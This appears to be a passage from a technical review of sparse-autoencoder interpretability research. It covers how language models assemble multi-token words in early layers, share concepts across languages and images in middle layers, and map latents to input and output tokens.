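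The studies also disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from a lexicon. Busigin and Pinter scaled the layer 1 MLP output up and down and found that the similarity changed smoothly, with no threshold. They concluded that the block does not look up discrete entries. But Kaplan and colleagues mean a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors, which could also respond smoothly, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

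A more serious limitation is that the patching experiments use only English words that have a single-token form. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no such form, so assembly matters most for them. The evidence for these words still comes from the repetition test and the probes. Busigin and Pinter say they don't know whether their two steps apply to such words.

### Position encoding and the length of the early stage

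To join "po" and "or", an attention head must find the token just before the current one. How easily it does this depends on how the model represents position. With learned absolute positions, the model adds a vector for each token's position to its embedding, and heads must identify neighbouring tokens from these vectors. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the comparison depends directly on the distance between two tokens.

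Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models and found both steps in all of them. They estimate that the process takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 in models with learned absolute positions. The table gives the first layer, counting from zero, at which patching the residual stream closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two fragments | Four fragments |
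|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi (a penalty for distance) | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned absolute | 36 | 7 | 15 |
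| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 14 |

Neither model size nor tokenizer explains why some models assemble words in earlier layers than others. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but one assembles words at layer 1 and the other at layer 5. None of the studies covered here trained the same model with both types of position encoding, and Busigin and Pinter call their explanation untested.

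Position encoding predicts how many layers a model needs to join tokens into words much better than it predicts what fraction of the model's layers that takes. Pythia 1B reaches the threshold in its fourth layer of 16, a quarter of the way through, whereas GPT-2 XL reaches it in its eighth of 48, a sixth of the way through.

This matters for dictionaries because many studies use GPT-2 small, which has learned absolute position embeddings and only 12 layers. It was not among the twelve models. If it needed as many layers as GPT-2 Large, joining tokens into words would take up two thirds of the model, and its layer 5 would be at a different stage from layer 5 in Gemma 2 2B.

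Some of the machinery is visible in GPT-2 small without running any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the attention in its first layer. The input there is just a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, so the score that a head gives to an earlier token j from the current token i splits into six terms:

score = (e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + e_i W p_j + p_i W e_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b e_j + b p_j) / σ_j

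W and b come from the head's weights, and σ is a normalising factor. Apart from the normalisation, the first term depends on the two tokens but not on their positions. Kamoda and colleagues computed it for every possible earlier token. In head 7, the best match for "iens" among all 50,257 tokens is "sap", as in "sapiens", and the second best is "Al", as in "Aliens". The two terms that involve only positions are higher for nearby tokens, so a "sap" just before "iens" scores highly on both token match and position.

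Kamoda and colleagues' suggestion that this one layer may contain the main mechanism looks doubtful, at least for the larger versions of GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter closed only 2.3% of the gap in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL by patching the residual stream at layer 1. A head can attend to the right fragment before the word is available to the rest of the model, and Kamoda and colleagues did not study the MLP.

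The first layer does more than join fragments. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that several first-layer heads in GPT-2 small together produce a rough summary of the surrounding text. Using the weights and a single calibration text, the study identified hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to high-level properties of the context, which counts against a strict version of the early claim.

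### Whole words in dictionaries

These experiments show detokenization in activations, but none of them used a sparse dictionary. No published study seems to have systematically tested whether sparse dictionaries trained on early layers have latents for whole multi-token words.

There is good reason to expect dictionary latents for compound words in early layers. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the MLP neurons of Pythia models for compound words such as "social security". Single neurons in the early layers responded to the right phrase but also to many unrelated ones. The sum of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. A latent's encoder also computes a weighted sum, so a dictionary trained on these neurons could find the same combination by itself.

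The examples so far are suggestive but few. *SAGE* (2025), which uses an agent to describe latents, includes one from the residual stream at layer 7 of 24 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. It fires most strongly on "heid" or "apartheid" and moderately on "apart". Nearby words such as "regime" strengthen its activation, so it may represent the subject as much as the word. *SAGE* also includes a latent at layer 11 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B that fires on fragments ending in "m", whatever the topic. The model has joined most two-fragment words well before that layer, so some information about spelling evidently remains after the fragments are joined.

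*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) covers all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. In layers 0 to 3, it reports mostly latents for single tokens and token pairs, and some for fragments of names. This fits Dooms and Wilhelm's observation that pairs matter more in later layers, which they connect to words that need several tokens. But a latent for a common pair could just as well represent "of the" as a word split into two tokens.

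Counts of single-token latents also don't show when whole words replace tokens. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found that 91% of such latents in GPT-2 small's residual-stream dictionaries are in layer 0. However, their detector accepts only complete words, so it cannot find latents for word fragments. The drop after layer 0 is also much more sudden than the joining of tokens into words in the larger GPT-2 models.

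Dictionaries may well lack latents for many of the words that early layers assemble. Tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split rare ones, so the assembled words tend to be rare, and a latent for a rare word would seldom reduce the training error. A dictionary could instead reconstruct "northeastern" from a latent for "astern" and another for compass directions, in which case no single latent would represent the word even though the model had assembled it.

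The Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B allow a direct test. In this model, the joining of two-fragment words reaches the 80% mark at layer 2. A researcher could find the latents that fire on the intact word "poor" and check at which layer they start to fire on "or" when it follows "po" but not when it follows "err". Studies that sample layer 0 and then layer 5 or 6, like those in the previous section, skip most of the layers where this should happen.

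It also matters which token researchers read the latents from. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) represents each word by the latents at its first token, on the grounds that the word's identity first becomes available there. That is usually too early for a word split into several tokens. When "Trending" is split into "Trend" and "ing", the latents at "Trend" cannot depend on "ing" at any layer.

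## Concepts shared across languages and images in the middle layers

A latent labelled "salt" may respond to the token or to the substance, and translation can distinguish these cases. The Chinese and English words for salt share no tokens, so a latent that fires on both must respond to something other than the token. A photograph of a salt cellar would test the same thing.

According to the common summary, shared latents should peak in the middle layers, so the most direct evidence comes from experiments that keep the meaning fixed while changing the language or the medium.

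### Measuring the overlap between translations

The simplest measure compares the latents that fire on a text with those that fire on its translation:

overlap = latents active on both versions / latents active on either version

Suppose that at one layer an English paragraph activates 400 latents and its French translation activates 500, with 300 active on both. Then 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 latents are active on at least one version, and the overlap is 300/600 = 0.5. This overlap needs a baseline because some latents fire on almost any text. A French paragraph on another subject might also activate 500 latents but share only 100 with the English one, for an overlap of 100/800 = 0.125. The shared content can account for only the difference between 0.5 and 0.125.

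Even that difference partly reflects shared names and numbers rather than shared meaning. A paragraph about the first moon landing and its translation both contain "1969" and "Armstrong", and unrelated paragraphs usually don't. The measure also gives a latent that fires weakly on one token the same weight as one that fires strongly throughout.

### Shared latents at a single layer

The best-known multilingual latent comes from Claude 3 Sonnet and fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and found this latent in the largest. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and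 Greek, and this latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each language.

The latent also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary only on text. The dictionary couldn't have learned to link the word and the picture from text alone, so Claude 3 Sonnet must already use similar directions for both. When the researchers set the latent to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

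Another latent fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero.

These examples show that such latents exist but not how common they are. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge latent and a few others for their simple interpretations, and they say these latents are not representative.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) measured how much models share representations of grammar across languages. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and in Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a probe and found the 32 latents that most influenced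 its output.

The overlap between languages reached 50%, which would mean about 21 shared latents for two lists of 32. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The results for Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B were largely similar, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require a balanced mix of languages in the training text.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages. The average accuracy of the Llama-3-8B probes fell to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

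A probe shows what a classifier can read from a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single latents while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one latent often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. But they generally had to set the latents well above their natural values, and some translations turned into nonsense.

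Both studies used only a middle layer, because their authors expected to find abstract features there, so neither can show a trend.

### Overlap from the first layer to the last

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, measured how the sharing of latents across languages varies by layer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer but can write to several. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded which latents fired anywhere in each version. For every layer and pair of languages, they compared the overlap in active latents between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

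Latents near the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were more often shared across languages, as the common summary predicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, which have no script in common. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the proportion of shared latents was more than twice as high in the larger model. The two models need separate dictionaries, so part of the difference might come from how well each dictionary fits its model.

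Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) later reported in *Circuits Updates* that longer texts have higher overlap, which complicates the overlap measure. They considered two explanations. Longer texts might accumulate more accidental activations, which would make the measure less trustworthy. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it processes the text, one that might be more similar across languages.

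To decide between them, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. Accidental activations should affect both sentences about equally, since they have similar lengths, but the last sentences overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Both results favour the second explanation, although Jermyn and Gurnee present the experiments as preliminary. Comparisons between layers should still use texts of the same length.

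Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same shape using a different measure. They trained their own GPT-2-style models with 12 layers on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the English share from 90% to 20%. For each latent, they counted the text sequences in each language that activated it. If p is a language's share of that count, the latent's multilingual score is

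H = −Σ p ln p / ln 5

A latent that fires equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one that fires only in Arabic scores 0. One that fires only in French and German, and equally often in each, scores ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43.

The average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again near the output, whatever the mixture of languages. Llama 3.2 1B, a public model with 16 layers, showed the same pattern. A model with only four layers had similar scores throughout, but it was also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so its depth may not be the only reason for the difference.

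Harrasse and colleagues weighted each latent in their average by how often it fires. They also found a few latents in the final layers that fire on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. These latents count heavily in the average, so they may partly explain why it falls near the output. An unweighted average would more directly measure the share of latents in the dictionary, which is what the common summary describes.

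Still, the two studies found both the rise and the fall, despite using different models, languages and measures. This is better support than the labels and interpretability scores could give.

### Swapping parts of "the opposite of small"

Overlap shows that latents fire together, but not that the model uses them in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a prompt that asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. They traced which latents contributed to the answer and found three components: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. Then they replaced the latents for one component and left the others unchanged.

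| Component | Latents replaced | Position | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite" with "synonym" | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | "Small" with "hot" | Early layers, at the word for "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | The original language with another | First few layers, last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

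The replacement latents for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is strong evidence that the model computes the answer independently of the language.

The circuits were not identical, though. Of the 27 latents that Lindsey and colleagues grouped into the shared parts, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. The synonym latents also had to be six times as active as they were on their original prompt, far outside their normal range.

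The operand latents fit the common summary less well. They are in the early layers, where latents should mostly depend on tokens, but latents from the English word "hot" can replace those for the French or Chinese word for "small". Similarly, Harrasse and colleagues found that latents in layer 0 of their own models sometimes link words with the same meaning in different languages when the tokenizer keeps words whole. When it splits Arabic words into small fragments, the layers up to layer 3 reassemble them. Low overlap in the early layers may therefore partly reflect words that the model has not yet assembled.

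The early layers also contain information about the language of the answer. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes patching experiments that similarly show that the model determines the language in earlier layers than the concept, and that researchers can change either one independently.

### Latents that belong to one language

If the model keeps track of the language from the first few layers to the last, there should be latents for it throughout. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found such latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. They ran parallel sentences in ten languages through each model and ranked the latents by

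ν = mean activation in one language − mean activation in the other languages

Most languages had one latent with a much higher ν than the rest. For example, one latent at layer 10 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B was strongly active in Chinese and hardly active in the other nine languages. Layer 10 is close to the middle of the model, where one would expect shared concepts based on the common summary.

These latents respond to the preceding text as well as the current token. When Deng and colleagues put a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish latents were more active on that noun than when it stood alone, and the latents for the noun's own language were less active. Both effects were larger in deeper layers.

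Deng and colleagues also took the top two latents for a language and removed their directions from the activation vector, one layer at a time. Prediction loss rose much more for text in that language than for text in the others, though the size of the increase varied considerably between layers. Because this method removes whatever other latents contribute along those directions too, it may have a larger effect than switching off only the two latents.

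Some "language-specific" latents were shared between French and Spanish. In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents, and removing it hurt performance on Spanish too. All six layers are in the middle half of the model, so some of the sharing there might be limited to related languages.

Choosing the top latents at every layer guarantees that there will be some to study everywhere, so this method cannot show where language latents are most common. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted them instead. They used dictionaries for the MLP output of every layer in Llama 3.2 1B and text in 15 languages. To qualify, a latent had to meet these conditions:

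- It fires on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language.
- In every other language, it fires less than half as often.

Only 540 of about two million latents qualified, most of them in the middle to late layers. Latents shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution. Those shared by nine to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

The fall towards the output matches the overlap results, but the rise from the first layers is much less clear here. This may be because the first condition excludes most latents for particular ideas. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, would never fire on 10% of the tokens in ordinary text. The widely shared latents that remain may respond to punctuation and common grammatical patterns, which a model can recognise in its early layers.

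When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the latents for one language in all layers at once, the model became worse at predicting that language, with relatively little effect on the others. Activating the latents barely affected the target language but could badly disrupt the others. With an empty prompt, activating them often made the model write in the target language, although stronger activation produced more incoherent text. Changing the English latents, however, had little effect on predictions. Harrasse and colleagues could also push their models towards another language by replacing only language latents in the late layers, though a fully correct prediction usually needed further changes.

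Deng and colleagues used the residual stream, while Andrylie and colleagues used the MLP output. This probably explains part of why they found language latents in different layers. The residual stream could carry a language signal through every layer even if the MLPs add most of the language-specific information in the later ones.

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) gives evidence that the language signal does persist. Martins and Dunn averaged the residual-stream vectors of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B, using 400,000 parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At layers 1, 8 and 16, about 98% to 99% of Portuguese and Spanish sentences were closest to the average for their own language, even though the two languages are very similar. The groups overlapped a little more at layer 8 than at layer 16, but they remained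 clearly separate.

Martins and Dunn take this as a challenge to the division between language-specific and language-neutral layers. The finding rules out a middle layer that no longer represents the input's language, but it is compatible with shared latents. An English sentence and its French translation can activate many of the same latents and still be far apart if each also activates a strong latent for its own language. The claim about the middle layers is therefore easier to defend for individual latents than for the whole vector.

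### Does the shared space lean towards English?

Chris Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a model trained mainly on English. *LangFIR* (2026) summarises their results as showing that the early layers encode general properties of the words, the middle layers map them into a space of concepts aligned with English, and the late layers move towards words in the target language. Even in a translation task that involves no English, the logit lens can show an English word before the correct word appears.

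One reading is that the model translates its input into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues preferred a weaker reading, in which the model works with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea with the semantic hub hypothesis, which proposes a single shared space for languages and other kinds of data, organised around whichever language dominates the training text. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a model's English representations could influence the code it writes.

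Latents that respond equally to several languages are evidence against a literal translation into English, but a model with such latents could still be biased toward English. Lindsey and colleagues found this bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where English works as a kind of default output. The shared latents that promote the answer "large" often act more strongly on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents, which depend more on additional latents for the output language.

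The logit lens could give misleading results for latents shared across languages. Suppose a latent fires on the idea of largeness in every language, but the model has mostly learned to turn it into the English word. The lens would show "large" for a French text, even if the model had not translated the text into English.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the answer depends on the method. They applied three probes to the same internal vectors:

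- The logit lens decodes each vector into words, and a classifier identifies their language.
- The tuned lens first applies a learned correction for each layer, so that the vector looks more like one from the last layer.
- The third probe learns where the vectors for each language usually lie at a given layer. It then estimates which language's region a new vector fits best.

On ordinary non-English questions, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the third probe did, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the model. The third probe favoured the question's language. The gap was largest for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1, and smaller for Apertus, the most multilingual family tested.

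Every probe has some bias. The tuned lens is trained to match the last layer's output, so it may show the output language at too early a layer. The third probe can only divide its output among languages and has no category for concepts that belong to none of them.

Part of the English signal does seem to come from the model. Bayazit and colleagues applied one decoding method to three models during translation tasks that did not involve English. English words had a relatively high probability in Llama 2 7B, a lower one in Aya-23-8B, and the lowest in Apertus-8B, so the probability fell as the models' multilingual ability increased.

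The most useful control is a 12-layer model that Harrasse and colleagues trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its multilingual scores rose and fell as before, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so a shared space can develop without English. Their other models suggest that English still affects the result, since the overlap between other languages' latents and those for English rose from 77% to 84% as the English share of the training data increased.

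A model's middle layers may favor other languages as well as English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) decoded the middle layers of an audio language model given English clips and prompts. Of the top words it could decode, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. For a clip of music, the word "music" appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once.

The dispute is partly about what "neutral" should mean. The shared latents are often neutral between languages in the inputs that activate them, but their effects on the output favour the dominant language. Describing the latents using only the text that activates them would miss this bias, while using only the logit lens would exaggerate it.

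### Where image and text latents meet

In many vision-language models, a separate network turns an image into a sequence of vectors. An adapter converts these into inputs for the language model, which processes them alongside the text tokens. Researchers can therefore apply a dictionary trained on text to the image positions at every layer.

Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, did this and looked for three signs that image vectors had begun to resemble text vectors:

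1. The text dictionary reconstructs the image vectors with much less error.
2. The number of active latents is similar to the number for text.
3. The descriptions of the most active latents match what is in the picture.

The results suggest that image vectors come to resemble text only in deeper layers. In the early layers, the text dictionary reconstructed image vectors badly and needed too many latents.

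*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that this delay does not occur in every language model. The depth at which images and text begin to share concepts therefore seems to depend on the model, and there is no general rule that it happens in the middle layers.

High reconstruction error in the early layers is also hard to interpret. The model may not yet have connected the image with a concept, or the adapter's output may have a length or direction absent from the dictionary's training data, which would make the error high even if the concept were present.

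Two other studies compare latents directly, without tracing them through the layers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the top 1% of latents for pictures of an object class with the top 1% for text about the same class in the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5. For most classes, some latents appeared in both groups, though the paper calls the experiment preliminary.

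In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) tried to count shared latents in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 latents in a dictionary for the 24th layer, three quarters of the way through the model. For each latent, a language model separately described the images and the texts that activated it most, and the latent counted as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. They classed 2,291 latents as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal.

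The count of 132 multimodal latents depends heavily on how similar the descriptions have to be, rising to 223 with a lower threshold and falling to 23 with a higher one. Lanza and colleagues chose the 24th layer because earlier work had found its visual latents the easiest to interpret, so we cannot tell from this count whether multimodal latents are more common there than in other layers.

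## What feature weights show about reading tokens and predicting them

The evidence so far depends on the text that researchers ran through the model, and sometimes on how they asked another model to describe it. A trained dictionary's weights don't change with the text. Researchers can compare these weights with the matrices the model uses to read and predict tokens, and work out which tokens a latent responds to and which it promotes. This comparison is most relevant to the early and late parts of the common summary.

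### Input scores and output scores

In a residual-stream dictionary, the vector x is the current token's embedding e plus the block outputs so far. For a latent with encoder direction r and bias b, the value that decides whether it fires is therefore

r · x + b = r · e + r · (sum of the block outputs so far) + b

The term r · e is the token's input score. Computing it for the whole vocabulary shows which tokens tend to activate the latent. The score leaves out everything the blocks have added, so it should be a better guide in the first layers than in later ones.

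The decoder direction w gives a second list. A latent with activation a adds a × w to the residual stream. If no later layer reacts to this, and ignoring the model's final rescaling of the vector, the logit of a token with output vector u changes by

a × (w · u)

Here w · u is the token's output score, and ranking tokens by this score is the same as applying the logit lens to the latent. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and used it on the model's internal vectors. Researchers now also use it to choose latents for steering, as in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025).

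Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and a latent has encoder direction (0.9, 0.2, 0) and decoder direction (0, −0.6, 0.8).

| Token | Embedding | Output vector | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | (1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| water | (0, 1, 0) | (0.1, −0.7, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0, −1) | 0 | −0.8 |

The latent fires mainly on "salt" and promotes "water", which would help the model write "salt water". Text that activates the latent would show that it fires on "salt" but not that it promotes "water".

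### Token lists from the first layer to the last

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed both lists for residual-stream dictionaries at every layer of three models. They used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers), and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). To decide whether a list was coherent, they used three metrics:

- Spelling similarity is the average, over all pairs among the top ten tokens, of 1 − (edits needed to turn one token into the other / length of the longer token). "http" and "https" differ by one letter, so they score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.
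- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens.
- Entropy is −Σ p ln p, after converting the 100 highest scores into probabilities p. It is low when a few tokens dominate and reaches its maximum of ln 100, about 4.605, when all 100 are equal.

None of these metrics has a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng took the median of each at one calibration layer and used it as the cut-off for every layer of the model. For output scores, they calibrated two thirds of the way through the model, at layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 27 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 20 in Llama. For input scores, they used layer 3 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama, and layer 6 in Gemma 2 9B. A latent had to pass the cut-off on all three metrics.

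Liu and Deng use "semantic" for latents that pass the test, but the test covers only tokens. At layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, one passing latent promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", while another promotes "Ex", "EXC" and "eks", which have little in common except spelling. A third promotes "your" in English, Thai and Korean, so a latent with a coherent token list can also be multilingual.

In the Gemma models, the share of latents with coherent output lists was high in the first layers, fell through the middle and rose again towards the end. The average across layers was 24.0% for the 2B model and 25.6% for the 9B model. The share with coherent input lists followed nearly the same U shape, averaging 24.7% and 25.2%.

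In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent input lists were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. The share of latents with coherent output lists started near zero and rose to over 50% at the last layer. The two shares crossed at layer 11, where less than 1% of latents had either kind of coherent list.

Llama's results look like the early and late parts of the common summary, with a middle stage tied to neither raw tokens nor predictions. A latent that fails both tests may represent an abstract concept, but it could just as well track a token's position in the text, or nothing in particular. The spelling metric also counts against latents that promote translations in different scripts. However, dropping any one metric raised the pass rate uniformly, so the spelling metric alone probably doesn't cause the dip in Gemma's middle layers.

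Both of Llama's curves partly measure distance from the ends of the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that different layers may represent the same feature differently. A latent at layer 20 could respond only to "salt" but have an incoherent input list because it reads "salt" from a direction that earlier blocks wrote. Liu and colleagues' results for isolated tokens suggest that even late latents in Gemma 2 2B often respond to particular tokens. The fall in Llama's input curve therefore shows that latents stop reading the original embedding, but not that they stop responding to particular tokens.

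### Why Gemma and Llama give different shapes

Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses one matrix both to read tokens and to score them for output, while Llama-3.1-8B uses two separate matrices. This can make the same early latent look very different.

In the three-token example, a simple latent that detects "salt" could have (1, 0, 0) as both its encoder and its decoder direction. Its input score is 1 for "salt" and 0 for the other tokens. Its output score is 0.1 for every token, and raising all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the latent seems to predict nothing. If the model had tied embeddings, each token's output vector would equal its embedding. The output score for "salt" would then be 1, and the latent would seem to predict another "salt" right after the first.

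Early decoder directions probably lie close to token embeddings, because the residual stream starts from those embeddings. In an untied model, such a direction would reveal little about predictions. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that a token's input and output vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.012 in the untied version of OLMo-1B, compared with 1 by definition in a tied model.

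Most latents on the left side of Gemma's U therefore probably read tokens, and most on the right side probably predict them. If so, Gemma's U and Llama's crossing curves are two forms of the same pattern. Someone who looked only at Gemma's output lists might conclude that its first layers already predict the next token.

The two roles can be hard to tell apart in GPT-2 small, which also has tied embeddings. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) describes a latent in the residual stream at layer 8 of 12 that has girls' names in its output list but also fires on girls' names. It fires on "Carol", and on "ole" when "Car" comes before it, but not on "ole" alone. The output list may simply reflect that the model has just read a girl's name, and Bloom and Lin say that tied embeddings make it unclear what is happening.

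Tying may also change the model itself. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear map between the tied OLMo-1B matrix and each matrix of the untied version. The tied matrix was more similar to the output matrix (0.719 on average) than to the input matrix (0.525). The output layer dominates the updates to the shared matrix early in training, so the first layers receive embeddings better suited to prediction than to reading. Some of the difference between Gemma and Llama might therefore be a real difference in their early layers. The two OLMo versions were also trained on somewhat different data, so tying may not explain all of their difference.

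The dictionaries differ too. Liu and Deng report that the average cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is about 0.8 in the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and is much lower in the Llama dictionaries. With one tied family and one untied model, we cannot isolate the effect of tying.

Qwen3 would allow a better comparison, because its models tie input and output embeddings up to 4B and separate them from 8B upwards. The Qwen3-Instruct suite covers the early layers of both the 4B and 8B models. If tying explains the left side of the U, early latents should have coherent output lists much more often in the 4B model than in the 8B model.

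The activation site probably matters as well. Andrylie and colleagues computed output lists for language-specific latents in Llama 3.2 1B. They found generic or mixed-language tokens in the early layers, and coherent vocabulary in one language only in deeper layers. One might expect coherent lists in the early layers too, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 among the tied models. But Andrylie and colleagues' method didn't favour simple token detectors, because their dictionaries cover the MLP output, which doesn't contain the token's embedding, and because they had selected latents that fire throughout a language.

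### How much the thresholds matter

The median is an arbitrary cut-off. Half of the latents at the calibration layer pass each metric by construction, so the averages of 24% and 26% largely result from this cut-off and don't estimate how many latents are about tokens.

Liu and Deng tested this by moving all three cut-offs together from the lenient 25th percentile to the strict 75th. For each setting, they ranked the layers by pass rate and compared the ranking with the original.

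| List | Model | Average pass rate at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile | Lowest rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Gemma 2 2B | 50.4%, 24.0%, 9.9% | 0.971 |
| Output | Gemma 2 9B | 50.5%, 25.6%, 10.0% | 0.953 |
| Output | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4%, 20.8%, 6.9% | 0.971 |
| Input | Gemma 2 2B | 48.8%, 24.7%, 2.7% | 0.720 |
| Input | Gemma 2 9B | 44.9%, 25.2%, 4.5% | 0.905 |
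| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5%, 8.9%, 3.2% | 0.785 |

The percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, but the order of the layers hardly changes for output lists. This answers the objection well for the output curves. The answer is weaker for input lists, where the correlation stays above 0.87 only between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Liu and Deng also kept the calibration layers fixed, so the sweep doesn't show what would happen with a different calibration layer.

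The entropy metric causes another problem for input lists. Its cut-offs there lie between 4.598 and 4.605, so a latent can pass with almost perfectly even scores. Liu and Deng don't rescale the encoder direction before computing the scores, and doubling its length would lower the entropy without changing the order of the tokens. If encoder directions are longer at some layers than others, that could affect the input curve.

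Liu and Deng had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judge whether each latent's top five tokens shared a meaning. It judged 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing latents at each of eight layers, for every model and type of list. Its judgments agreed well with the metrics, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the failing latents had failed all three metrics, so the test left out borderline cases, for which the cut-offs matter most.

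### Removing latents from a running model

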